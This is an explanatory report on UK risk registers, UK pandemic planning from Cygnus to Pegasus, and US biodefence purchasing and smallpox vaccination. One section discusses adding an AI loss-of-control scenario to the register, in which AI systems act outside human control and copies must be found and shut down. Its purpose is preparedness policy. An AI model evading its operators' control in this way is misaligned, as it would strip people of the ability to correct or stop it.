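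Likelihood means the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards. The period is two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because these can change much faster. For malicious risks, assessors weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

These periods make the percentages hard to compare with yearly figures. If P is the chance over T years, and the chance is the same each year regardless of what happened before, the yearly chance is:

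p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The government gives a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance over five years. The lower figure becomes 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or 1.0% a year, and the higher one becomes 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or 5.6%. The same formula converts the other bands:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accidents and natural hazards | Yearly chance, malicious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |
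| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |

The Cabinet Office uses one scale so that readers can compare the two groups directly. But at the boundaries between bands, an attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year as an accident with the same score. The labels can also mislead, because a 5% to 25% likelihood is "high" in the UK government's guide but "highly unlikely" in the standard vocabulary of British intelligence analysts, which the register also uses.

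Impact covers seven dimensions:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries and evacuations
- essential services, such as water, energy, transport and healthcare
- economic damage
- public behaviour and outrage
- security, including the police, armed forces and borders
- international order and Britain's foreign relations
- the environment

Assessors score each dimension separately and combine the results. On the scale for deaths, the upper limit of each band is about five times that of the one before. The moderate band goes up to 200 deaths and the significant band up to 1,000. Anything above 1,000 deaths, or 2,000 casualties, is catastrophic. A risk that kills fewer people can still have a high overall score if it does enough damage in other ways.

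### A pandemic, a power cut and a cyber attack

In the 2026 edition, a pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 1% to 5.6% chance a year. Influenza pandemics of all severities have historically occurred at a rate of about 4% a year, which is within that range. Officials raised the likelihood after Covid-19 and made the scenario less specific to one disease, according to an NSRA chapter in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024).

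In June 2026, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published a higher figure, putting the chance of a pandemic caused by influenza or a new coronavirus above 25% over five years (Le Net, 2026, *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*). UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment* uses a similar method and the same five-year period. Both estimates could be right if UKHSA had a milder pandemic in mind, because each likelihood applies to a particular scenario rather than to every possible pandemic.

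A national power outage would also have a catastrophic impact, but its likelihood is below 5%, or at most about 1% a year. Great Britain has never lost power nationwide. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* cited a 2019 grid failure in South America as evidence that it could happen. Officials have since added lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Their main concern is that a total failure would quickly knock out water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications.

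Serious cyber attacks are more likely but score lower for impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that three new entries, for attacks on data centres, water systems and police systems, each have a 5% to 25% likelihood over two years and a moderate impact. In the water scenario, destructive software leaves a company unable to see or control its equipment, and recovery takes several months.

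Some cyber attacks would be far worse. In the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, another scenario from 2023, attackers shut down the whole electricity grid. Readers cannot always find such cases on the chart, because officials combine some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plot only the average score. A group of one catastrophic risk scored 5 and four limited risks each scored 2 would average 2.6 and look moderate at most.

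### What the scores hide

The top impact band has no upper limit. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2023 register's pandemic scenario involved up to 840,000 deaths, assuming that neither government action nor changes in behaviour slowed the disease. An accident that killed 1,100 people could get the same impact score. If each had a 5% chance of happening over five years, the expected deaths would be 42,000 for the pandemic and 55 for the accident, but both would be in the same cell of the chart. If the fivefold bands continued upwards, the pandemic would score 9, and an event that killed everyone in Britain would score 11.

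The 2026 edition puts a pandemic and a water infrastructure failure in the same cell, though they are very different risks. Officials raised the impact of a water infrastructure failure to catastrophic after further analysis of its effect on essential services. It now ranks with a pandemic as one of the two most severe risks facing the country, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). Grouping them may be reasonable for an emergency planner, since either event would overwhelm normal services, but it is much less useful to a minister dividing money between them.

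For most risks, the register plots a single main scenario rather than the full set that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. That scenario must be "reasonable", so the register also omits anything much worse. Suppose a pandemic with 840,000 deaths has a 5% chance over five years, and an extreme version with 10 million deaths has a 0.5% chance. The extreme version has the higher expected loss, 50,000 deaths against 42,000, but an owner might exclude it as too unlikely.

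There are good reasons for the exclusion. Without a common rule, one department could submit the best case for its risk while another submitted the worst. Local emergency services also need a scenario they have the resources to prepare for. Officials plan for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, so a hospital's generator is useful whatever caused the blackout. But a stockpile and a staffing plan sized for the reasonable worst case may be of little help in a disaster ten times as large, and the register doesn't show how likely such a disaster is.

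The scale also loses detail at its low end, where the lowest likelihood band covers any accident or natural hazard with a yearly chance below about 1 in 2,500. Under the old entry threshold of 1 in 100,000, one risk in this band could be 40 times as likely as another.

The short time span also makes the register slow to include growing risks. A technology that is harmless today but could be very dangerous in ten years has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe in the next five. It would enter the register only when the danger was near, and laws, research and treaties may take longer to prepare than the time left.

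Finally, assessors count mainly the harm done within the UK, even when a disaster starts abroad. For example, the register includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, but assessors don't base its score mainly on the deaths in those countries. A government can defend this approach as a way to plan its own emergency services, but it means officials cannot read the register as a ranking of global catastrophes.

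### The reviews of 2021

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method used for the 2019 NSRA. The Academy interviewed people who manage risk in government and industry and drew on 17 case studies. Its report, *Building resilience*, recommended that officials consider several scenarios for each risk, examine how one failure could cause another, and update an assessment when the risk changes rather than at fixed intervals. It also recommended basing decisions more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood.

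That last proposal is attractive for rare catastrophes because people often dispute their probability. The Academy suggested asking decision-makers what they would most regret. But officials who ignored likelihood altogether would have no way to choose among many terrible possibilities, which is also the problem with Cheney's one percent doctrine.

A House of Lords committee finished its own inquiry in December 2021 with the report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee criticised the government's risk assessment for its secrecy and short time span, and proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience headed by a chief risk officer.

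The government accepted much of this, and the Academy wrote that officials had adopted many of its recommendations. In the assessment completed in 2022, the government lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. It began to describe more variations on each main scenario, and by the 2025 edition it had replaced the two-yearly cycle with continuous updates. It now describes the register as "transparent by default", though it still withholds some highly sensitive risks.

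The government did not create the office the Lords proposed. The Cabinet Office still runs the system, and since 2025 has done so through a directorate that also manages crises. The government also kept likelihood as one of the chart's two axes rather than making it a secondary consideration. The longer period helps with slow-moving hazards, but it is still only five years, roughly one electoral term, so it does little for dangers a decade away.

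Continuous updates can make the register more accurate if someone notices changes in time. In the 2025 edition, officials raised the likelihood of disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3, a chance of 1% to 5%. By July 2026 the Cabinet Office was reporting higher energy costs from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil. A single event cannot show that the score was too low, because risks with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Judging the scores would require a record of many forecasts over many years, which is harder to keep when officials often revise the scenarios.

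### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Earlier assessments also included chronic risks, the government's term for continuing problems that do damage over years. The owner of a chronic risk had to describe it as an increase over a stated period so that it would fit the same scoring system. This was awkward for problems such as organised crime, which don't start or stop on a particular day.

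Officials removed chronic risks from the NSRA in 2022 and later built a separate method for them. The UK government published the first result, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, from climate change and antimicrobial resistance to skills shortages. The analysis describes probability scores as less effective for problems this persistent and interconnected. It draws on evidence about the present state of each risk and workshops on how each might develop, and it maps which risks could make others worse. It gives no likelihoods on the register's scale, so it can't show whether AI or a pandemic deserves more money.

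AI appears there under technology, as "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". The reasoning is that AI affects jobs, security and public trust gradually and across many sectors, so laws and long-term policy suit it better than an emergency plan. But in 2023 the Cabinet Office wrote that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks.

An AI-assisted cyber attack counts as acute, like any other cyber attack, because it happens at a particular time and needs an immediate response. According to the UK government's guide, AI can automate attacks, make them faster and allow less skilled people to carry them out. These changes affect how likely an attack is, so risk owners can raise the score of the existing entry without creating a new one. Whenever owners update their risks, they must also provide evidence of how AI and other chronic problems could make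 an emergency worse.

Officials can revise their assessment of an acute risk whenever the evidence changes, but they plan to publish the next Chronic Risks Analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. That may be often enough for demographic change, but AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time.

### Whether loss of control should have its own entry

In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no. He wrote that the government kept all risks under review and that AI already featured as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own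 AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

A week later, Narayan (2026), a minister from that department, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including the possibility of very rapid progress. None of the new risks the government described in July concerned loss of control.

Jarvis's answer shows that officials have considered such scenarios, but neither it nor a department's own list shows how officials rate them against a pandemic or a power cut. For a separate entry, an owner would have to write down a scenario, estimate its likelihood and impact, and defend the result to outside experts. The entry would also list what an emergency response would need, and local planners and businesses could see it.

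AI's presence on the chronic list is a weak reason to leave it off the acute one, because several subjects appear on both. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers changes in terrorism and cyber threats, animal diseases and plant pests, while the register has entries for individual terrorist attacks, cyber attacks and outbreaks of foot and mouth disease. Officials could likewise cover AI's gradual effects in the analysis and a sudden loss of control in the register.

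The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. Under the older method, officials could leave out a risk if they had too little information to assess it. A catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened, and an expert panel might propose likelihoods in any of the five bands. Yet the register already includes a national power outage, which Britain has never had, and it can show a wide range of uncertainty. The new entry for a digital outage has a likelihood from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The digital outage has better precedents, though, including the worldwide IT failure of July 2024, which its owner could use as a starting point.

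Another objection is that a new entry would duplicate existing ones, adding paperwork but little preparedness. If an AI system disabled the power grid, for example, hospitals would need the same generators as after a cyber attack. Under the older method, the steering group that considered new risks asked whether a scenario had consequences that no other entry covered, and whether it was much more likely than similar ones.

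Ending a loss of control over an AI system would require a response distinct enough to justify at least one acute scenario in the register, even if its likelihood were very uncertain. Engineers can restart a failed grid, and police can arrest human attackers or block their access. After a loss of control, responders might have to find and shut down copies of a system that was still acting, possibly with help from companies in other countries. Existing plans for power cuts would not cover who had the authority to order this or how to check that it had worked.

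The register's method would still fit the subject badly. An owner would have to choose between the two-year period for malicious risks and the five-year one for accidents, although an AI system acting against its operators' wishes does not clearly belong to either group. The owner would also have to exclude highly unlikely extremes. This might leave a serious but contained incident with a moderate score and omit permanent loss of control, which most worries many specialists. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing a second, more extreme scenario beside the first, as they already publish separate scenarios for floods.

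## UK pandemic planning before and after Covid-19

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. A pandemic had been at the top of the government's risk registers for a decade. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. The inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, can compel witnesses to give evidence.

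Her evidence suggests that officials had planned for the wrong disease and had also not finished those plans.

### Two scenarios for infectious disease

Before Covid-19, the government's risk assessments contained two reasonable worst-case scenarios for human disease. One was an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill. The other was an outbreak of a newly emerging infection, which officials assumed would be far smaller:

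| Year of assessment | Deaths, influenza pandemic | Deaths, emerging infection | Other casualties, emerging infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

The 200 deaths assumed in 2019 would count as moderate on the current register's scale. Covid-19 killed about 51,000 people in the UK in its first six months, according to UKHSA, roughly 250 times as many.

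The health department had based the smaller scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus that spread through several countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed case in Britain. The department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that a new infection was likely, but said it could add nothing more about the likelihood or impact.

Officials left out a coronavirus pandemic because they assumed that influenza could represent every kind of pandemic. The rule against very unlikely risks can hardly explain the omission. In 2014 and 2016 officials excluded a risk only if its chance over five years was below 1 in 20,000, and two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had emerged since 2002.

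In the emerging infection scenario, officials in 2019 assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the infection, while the influenza scenario took no account of any countermeasures. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build mass testing and tracing, because a small outbreak would not need it and nobody had considered what it could do against a large one.

Britain's facilities matched the smaller scenario. England's four specialist centres for dangerous airborne infections had two beds each. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that his agency had expected a few hundred cases of such diseases and had never planned for mass testing or contact tracing.

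Officials repeatedly wrote in risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, the government produced only interim plans that individual health agencies had written for SARS and MERS. She was not convinced that a national plan had ever existed.

### A strategy for coping with the deaths

When Covid-19 arrived, the UK's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Its planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. For the UK's 2020 population of about 67 million, that would mean about 837,500 deaths. The planners aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

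British planners thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either abroad or on arrival in Britain. They therefore planned to rely mainly on voluntary measures, such as staying at home when ill, and did not discuss suppression, which means restricting contact enough to reverse the spread. When officials called the country well prepared, they meant that it could manage the number of deaths they had planned for.

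The health department believed it could adapt the strategy to other respiratory diseases, but had not updated it when Covid-19 arrived. The government then largely abandoned it. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that lockdown was improvised, with no guidelines for when to use it or clear expectations of what it would achieve.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Two exercises in 2016 had given officials a chance to find these problems. In February, health agencies held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing.

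The health department did not assign these actions to anyone. It completed some only partly, and never produced the planned briefing on South Korea or the comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. South Korea had meanwhile built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and used this network to identify and isolate cases in January 2020.

Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, tested the response to an influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, local agencies and six prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. It assumed that up to half the population had been affected, with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

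The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, and its main conclusion was that British plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead could not expand enough, and many participants did not understand what a pandemic on this scale would involve. The exercise tested plans for the disease that officials had ranked highest, so planning for the wrong virus explains only part of the failure in 2020.

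In February 2017 a subcommittee of Britain's National Security Council agreed to examine three ideas: keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for several kinds of pandemic, and using more radical measures to control transmission. The Cabinet Office and the health department then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but left all three ideas out of the board's work plan, which covered social care, excess deaths, staff absence and emergency legislation.

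That August, Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, reported that the health department had not committed enough resources to the work. The deadline slipped from early 2018 to 2019. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government was also using its emergency planners to prepare for a possible no-deal Brexit. Hallett found that pandemic preparedness never became a priority again. The ministerial subcommittee did not meet after February 2017.

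Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. Hallett found that departments had often recorded recommendations from exercises without acting on them, or had forgotten them. They also shared the results too narrowly. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the groups that coordinate local emergency services, had taken part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022.

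### The Inquiry's findings and the officials' defence

Hallett criticised the choice of scenario and the neglect of prevention. She also found that officials had assessed each risk separately, paid too little attention to vulnerable people, and failed to connect their assessments with what the country could do. She called the organisations responsible for emergency planning "labyrinthine in their complexity".

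Responsibility was also split. The Cabinet Office ran the risk assessment, the health department wrote the disease scenarios, and the Treasury helped assess economic impact but planned only for financial and economic emergencies. None of them worked out in advance what shutting much of the economy would cost. British economic output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. In 2022 a government board called the lack of a full risk assessment for such measures a "significant gap".

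Several witnesses defended parts of the old approach, and some described Covid-19 as a black swan, an unprecedented event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, including one at pandemic scale. She accepted that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk.

Hammond argued that her secretariat lacked the staff to develop many pandemic scenarios, and that it was more realistic to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. This is a sound reason not to plan separately for every virus, but officials needed only one more scenario to cover a new infection that spread widely. Her approach also depended on having general capabilities to adapt, and the UK had none for mass contact tracing.

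George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for a population staying at home for months. He added that a contingency plan is useless if the country cannot pay for it. Hallett agreed that flexible public finances matter, but thought the Treasury could still have prepared a range of economic options.

Hancock told the Inquiry that the assumption that a pandemic could not be stopped had done more damage than the focus on influenza. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed. He accepted that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to plan for when all else failed. The assumption matters for influenza too, because a government that never plans to slow the spread of a virus will have little ready to slow it. Hancock did not challenge the strategy during his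 18 months in charge before the pandemic, which weakens his criticism.

### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves (Scottish Government, 2026). The first since her report was Exercise Pegasus, held on three days in September and October 2025. Participants responded to a new enterovirus from a fictional island as it emerged and then had to be contained and mitigated (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

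Pegasus improved on Cygnus by starting with the virus's emergence and using a disease other than influenza. Its objectives, set out in NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, included deciding whether to contain, control or mitigate the disease. The organisers did not try to test every pandemic arrangement.

The government has published few findings. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that interim results had gone into the draft of a new pandemic strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for the summer, with a full report due in winter 2026. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that in feedback from 17 local resilience forums on an earlier tabletop exercise, Solaris, participants complained of inconsistent guidance and problems with resources.

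### A new strategy and about £1 billion

In March 2026 the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. All four UK governments endorsed its principles, and the detailed actions for England run to 2030. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* lists the main commitments:

- UKHSA will build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing.
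- The government will keep replenishing protective equipment and build up stocks of testing chemicals.
- Officials will draft legislation for a range of pathogens and prepare options for restricting contact.
- Departments will review their plans to keep essential services running.

These commitments address the lack of planning to prevent spread more directly than any new risk score could. The money also seems small compared with the cost of another pandemic. Hallett cites an estimate that Covid-19 will cost the government more than £376 billion. If a similar pandemic has a 5% chance of occurring within five years, the lower end of the register's range, the expected cost is £18.8 billion. Spending £1 billion would then pay for itself if it cut that cost by a little over 5%, without counting the lives saved. This calculation does not establish whether the new services will achieve that, or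 whether £1 billion is enough to build them.

### UKHSA's ranking of health risks

UKHSA's Health Security Risk Assessment, published in June 2026, covers 22 risks, including pandemics, heatwaves and drug-resistant gonorrhoea. Its scoring closely follows the national register's but puts more emphasis on harm to health and health services. It also sets a higher threshold for a catastrophic death toll, at more than 5,000 deaths compared with the register's 1,000.

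The two highest risks are an influenza pandemic and a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. In the influenza scenario, 33.5 million people have symptoms and 4% of them need hospital care. A quarter of those patients, or about 335,000 people over two years, need the highest level of critical care. The economic cost is £1.9 trillion. The coronavirus scenario involves 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year, 500 times the number of deaths assumed in 2019 for an emerging infection. It includes the effects of restrictions, testing and a vaccine that takes about three months to develop and begin rolling out.

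UKHSA left out "Disease X", an unknown pathogen, because it considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios. That is more plausible with 22 scenarios than with two, but before 2020 officials similarly assumed that a new pandemic would resemble influenza. UKHSA also has no pandemic scenario for a non-respiratory disease, and none for an enterovirus, although the government had just rehearsed an enterovirus pandemic in Pegasus.

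UKHSA rates the impact of other emerging infections, such as Ebola and Nipah virus, as minor to limited, partly because it expects to detect and contain them early. This repeats part of an older assumption, although stating it openly is an improvement. Planners still need to know how bad an outbreak would be if detection failed.

### Which faults the changes address

The reforms deal with some of Hallett's criticisms much better than others:

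| Fault before 2020 | Main changes | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only one pandemic scenario | Separate influenza and coronavirus scenarios; an enterovirus exercise | UKHSA has no pandemic scenario outside respiratory disease |
| Little planning to prevent spread | Large-scale testing and tracing; prepared options for restrictions | Some of England's improvements may not be ready until 2030 |
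| Separate assessment of connected risks | A scenario for several winter health problems at once | UKHSA still assesses its other risks in isolation |
| Too little attention to vulnerable people | Ratings of the effect on five groups, including care home residents and prisoners | Some ratings have little evidence behind them |
| Weak link between risk scores and capabilities | About £1 billion for health protection | UKHSA's assessment gives no guidance on managing the risks |
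| Unclear responsibility | A review of the government's crisis response framework | One department still leads on pandemics |

The last weakness concerns the lead department model, under which one ministry takes charge of planning for an emergency that falls mainly within its field. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, Hallett wanted to abolish this model for emergencies that affect the whole country and put the Cabinet Office in charge, with the power to monitor other departments and take problems to a Cabinet-level committee. The government has not adopted this recommendation. All four governments had replied to her report by January 2025, but in December a health minister confirmed that the UK still used the model for every phase of emergency planning and that the health department would lead in a pandemic, as Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025)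 records.

There is a case for keeping responsibility for pandemic planning in the health department, which has most of the medical expertise and runs the largest part of the response. Moving it to the Cabinet Office would not be enough, because the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board stopped meeting for a year while the Cabinet Office was co-chairing it. Someone with authority over several departments would also have to check that the work was finished.

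## US biodefence since 2001

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In the years that followed, US officials prepared mainly for deliberate biological attacks, and had to choose which of more than a dozen possible weapons to buy medicines against.

A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or test developed or stockpiled against a biological, chemical or nuclear threat. Drug companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing one, since the government might be the only large customer and might not buy. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 allowed the government to promise to buy a product before it was fully developed.

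### From a suspected threat to a contract

Two departments share the work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assesses the threat, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides what to buy. An archived government page, *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, describes the steps:

1. DHS ranks biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents by the risk that terrorists would use them.
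2. For the highest-ranked agents, analysts review the intelligence and model a "highly plausible" attack to estimate how many people it would expose.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether the agent is a material threat, meaning one serious enough to affect national security.
4. HHS estimates the effect on public health and checks whether an effective countermeasure already exists.
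5. If none does, a group of health, defence and security agencies works out what the country needs and how to get it.
6. The two departments ask the president, or the White House budget director acting for him, to release the money.

HHS then signs a contract that fixes the quantity and price. Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) explains that HHS can do this up to ten years before it expects delivery. It may pay up to half the price as the company meets milestones, and pays the rest only on delivery. The first contract, in November 2004, offered VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a milestone, and HHS cancelled the contract in 2006 at a cost of about $2 million. The terms had limited taxpayers' losses, but after two years the government still had no new vaccine.

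The legal test for a material threat contains no minimum probability. A finding allows HHS to use the fund but doesn't set the order in which to tackle threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* noted that the process for choosing purchases had changed several times in the programme's early years. A finding could also remain in place after the intelligence behind it was out of date. In 2014 Congress was considering a bill that would have required DHS to check whether each agent on the list should stay on it.

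Unknown pathogens fit this process badly. DHS can't easily rank an agent that nobody has identified, or model an attack with it.

### What the money bought

In the first ten years HHS committed $3.3 billion to countermeasures. The Congressional Research Service figures break down as follows:

| Threat | Project BioShield contracts, 2004 to early 2014 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | $1,456 million | 44% |
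| Smallpox | $1,085 million | 33% |
| Botulinum toxin | $476 million | 14% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $234 million | 7% |
| Nerve agents | $58 million | 2% |
| Eight other material threats | Nothing | 0% |

HHS (2006) explained this concentration by saying that it had first pursued the highest-priority threats for which a product was already fairly well advanced. This approach stockpiles products sooner, but it leaves a threat with no promising product uncovered, however dangerous it is. The Congressional Research Service listed other legitimate reasons for passing over a threat. For example, an ordinary commercial medicine may already work against it, or officials may doubt that they could distribute a product in time.

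Critics argue that the focus on anthrax and smallpox crowded out preparation for influenza and diseases nobody had yet seen. Their best evidence concerns the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal government's reserve of medicines and equipment, whose budget is about half a billion dollars a year. The New York Times' *U.S. Bet Big on Covid Vaccine Manufacturer Even as Problems Mounted* (2021) reported that Emergent BioSolutions' anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of that budget for most of the previous decade. The company had lobbied for the purchases. Buntz (2021), in *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit*, wrote that this left little money for responding to a pandemic. The White House promised an audit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*.

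The charge of neglecting influenza is weaker against Project BioShield, because Congress had restricted the fund to countermeasures against terrorist weapons and HHS could not have spent it on influenza. Congress could redirect the money, and in 2009 it moved $137 million, about 2% of the original $5.6 billion, to pandemic influenza. It moved much larger sums to research and development. HHS also had other money for influenza, so the BioShield table alone can't show how far the government neglected the disease.

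A rough comparison suggests why the critics were worried. Influenza pandemics have occurred at a rate of about 4% a year, and the one in 1957 killed about 60,000 Americans, which gives an expected toll of 2,400 deaths a year. An anthrax attack that killed 10,000 people would need a 24% yearly probability to match that. How to divide the money should depend on how many deaths each purchase would prevent, which this comparison doesn't measure. A vaccine that already exists may save more lives per dollar than research that fails. But a planner defending the choice to spend nearly half the stockpile budget on one vaccine would need numbers to show that it does.

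Vaccines expire, so HHS has also used BioShield contracts to replace anthrax and smallpox vaccines it had bought earlier. A federal advisory board warned in 2013 that replacement costs would increasingly strain the stockpile. Officials sometimes reduce a requirement, however. In 2012 the government decided it needed only about 107,000 of the 200,000 doses of botulism antitoxin it had ordered in 2006, according to CIDRAP News' *BioShield report shows growth in biodefense stockpile* (2012).

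### The smallpox vaccinations of 2003

Vaccinating people carries risks that stockpiling a vaccine does not, as officials had learned from the swine flu campaign of 1976. On 13 December 2002 President Bush announced that the government would vaccinate soldiers and civilian health workers against smallpox, a disease that no longer existed outside laboratories. He said the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

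Only two known repositories held the smallpox virus, one in Russia and one in the United States, but officials feared that others had kept some. They suspected Iraq, based on information from the 1990s. The government never formally linked the vaccination campaign to Iraq, although remarks by several officials seemed to do so. The Iraq War began in March 2003, and a Senate committee later found the evidence that Iraq had the virus to be weak. In *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the Institute of Medicine committee that advised CDC on the campaign could only assume that this intelligence had shaped the policy.

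The government planned to vaccinate people in three phases, starting with about 500,000 members of health response teams in 30 days. The second phase would cover up to 10 million health workers, police officers and firefighters, and the third, from 2004, any member of the public who insisted. State plans covered 439,584 people in the first phase, of whom almost 40,000, or 9%, took part.

The 2003 smallpox vaccination campaign was failing before its side effects made the news. After a slow start in January, clinics vaccinated 3,000 to 5,000 people a week, a pace at which the first phase would have taken at least 20 months. In late March three people, two of them civilians, died of heart attacks after vaccination. By the end of April only a few hundred people a week were coming forward, and only five came forward in August 2004. Later analysis found no more deaths among those vaccinated than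 would normally occur in such a group.

Military doctors found that the smallpox vaccine was likely to be causing inflammation of the heart, which nobody had listed among its expected side effects. Among civilians, the CDC recorded 21 suspected or probable cases in 2003, roughly one for every 1,900 people vaccinated. Most other serious complications known from the past did not occur, probably because clinics screened volunteers carefully.

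Health workers had not been hostile to the idea. In two surveys in late 2002, 61% and 73% of respondents, mostly emergency department staff, said they were willing to be vaccinated. Several things changed their minds:

- Workers who fell ill might lose wages, and no federal scheme would compensate them. Congress passed one only at the end of April, when the campaign had nearly stopped.
- Hospitals feared that vaccinated staff would pass the vaccine virus to vulnerable patients and that the hospital would be liable. About a third planned to opt out.
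- Some workers suspected that the campaign had more to do with the war than with public health.
- The government asked them to accept a known risk while telling them almost nothing about the risk of an attack.

The US defence department (DoD) vaccinated 27,700 health workers and found no case in which one infected a patient, though the fear that this could happen was reasonable.

The missing threat assessment mattered most. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, a modelling study, found that the probability of an attack influenced a person's decision more than any other variable. As a simplified example, suppose a nurse considers smallpox 100 times as bad as heart inflammation, and puts her risk of inflammation from the vaccine at 1 in 1,900. Vaccination is worthwhile for her if her chance of catching smallpox is above 1 in 190,000. If an attack would infect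 one health worker in 1,000, she should accept the vaccine only if the chance of an attack is above about 0.5%. This calculation leaves out her patients' interests and the possibility of vaccinating her after an attack, but a fuller one would still need an estimate of the probability of an attack.

The government kept the security assessment behind its smallpox vaccination policy secret. The Institute of Medicine found that officials had offered only a vague explanation for departing from the advice of the CDC's own vaccine committee. Secrecy may have protected intelligence sources, but the government could still have published a broad range for the risk, or explained how many vaccinated workers the country needed and why.

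The smallpox vaccination campaign never established how many vaccinated people the country needed. When vaccinations fell short, CDC suggested that as few as 50,000 vaccinated people could respond effectively, but gave no evidence for the figure. The 40,000 people vaccinated might therefore have been most of what the country needed or less than a tenth of it. Some local health agencies had cut other work to pay for the campaign. When monkeypox, a disease related to smallpox, broke out in the Midwest in May and June 2003, 13 days passed before anyone alerted CDC.

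### Biosecurity staff at the White House

Biosecurity is the work of preventing and preparing for dangerous outbreaks of any origin. No single federal agency is responsible for it, so the White House has to coordinate the work. Presidents have repeatedly reorganized the staff who do this.

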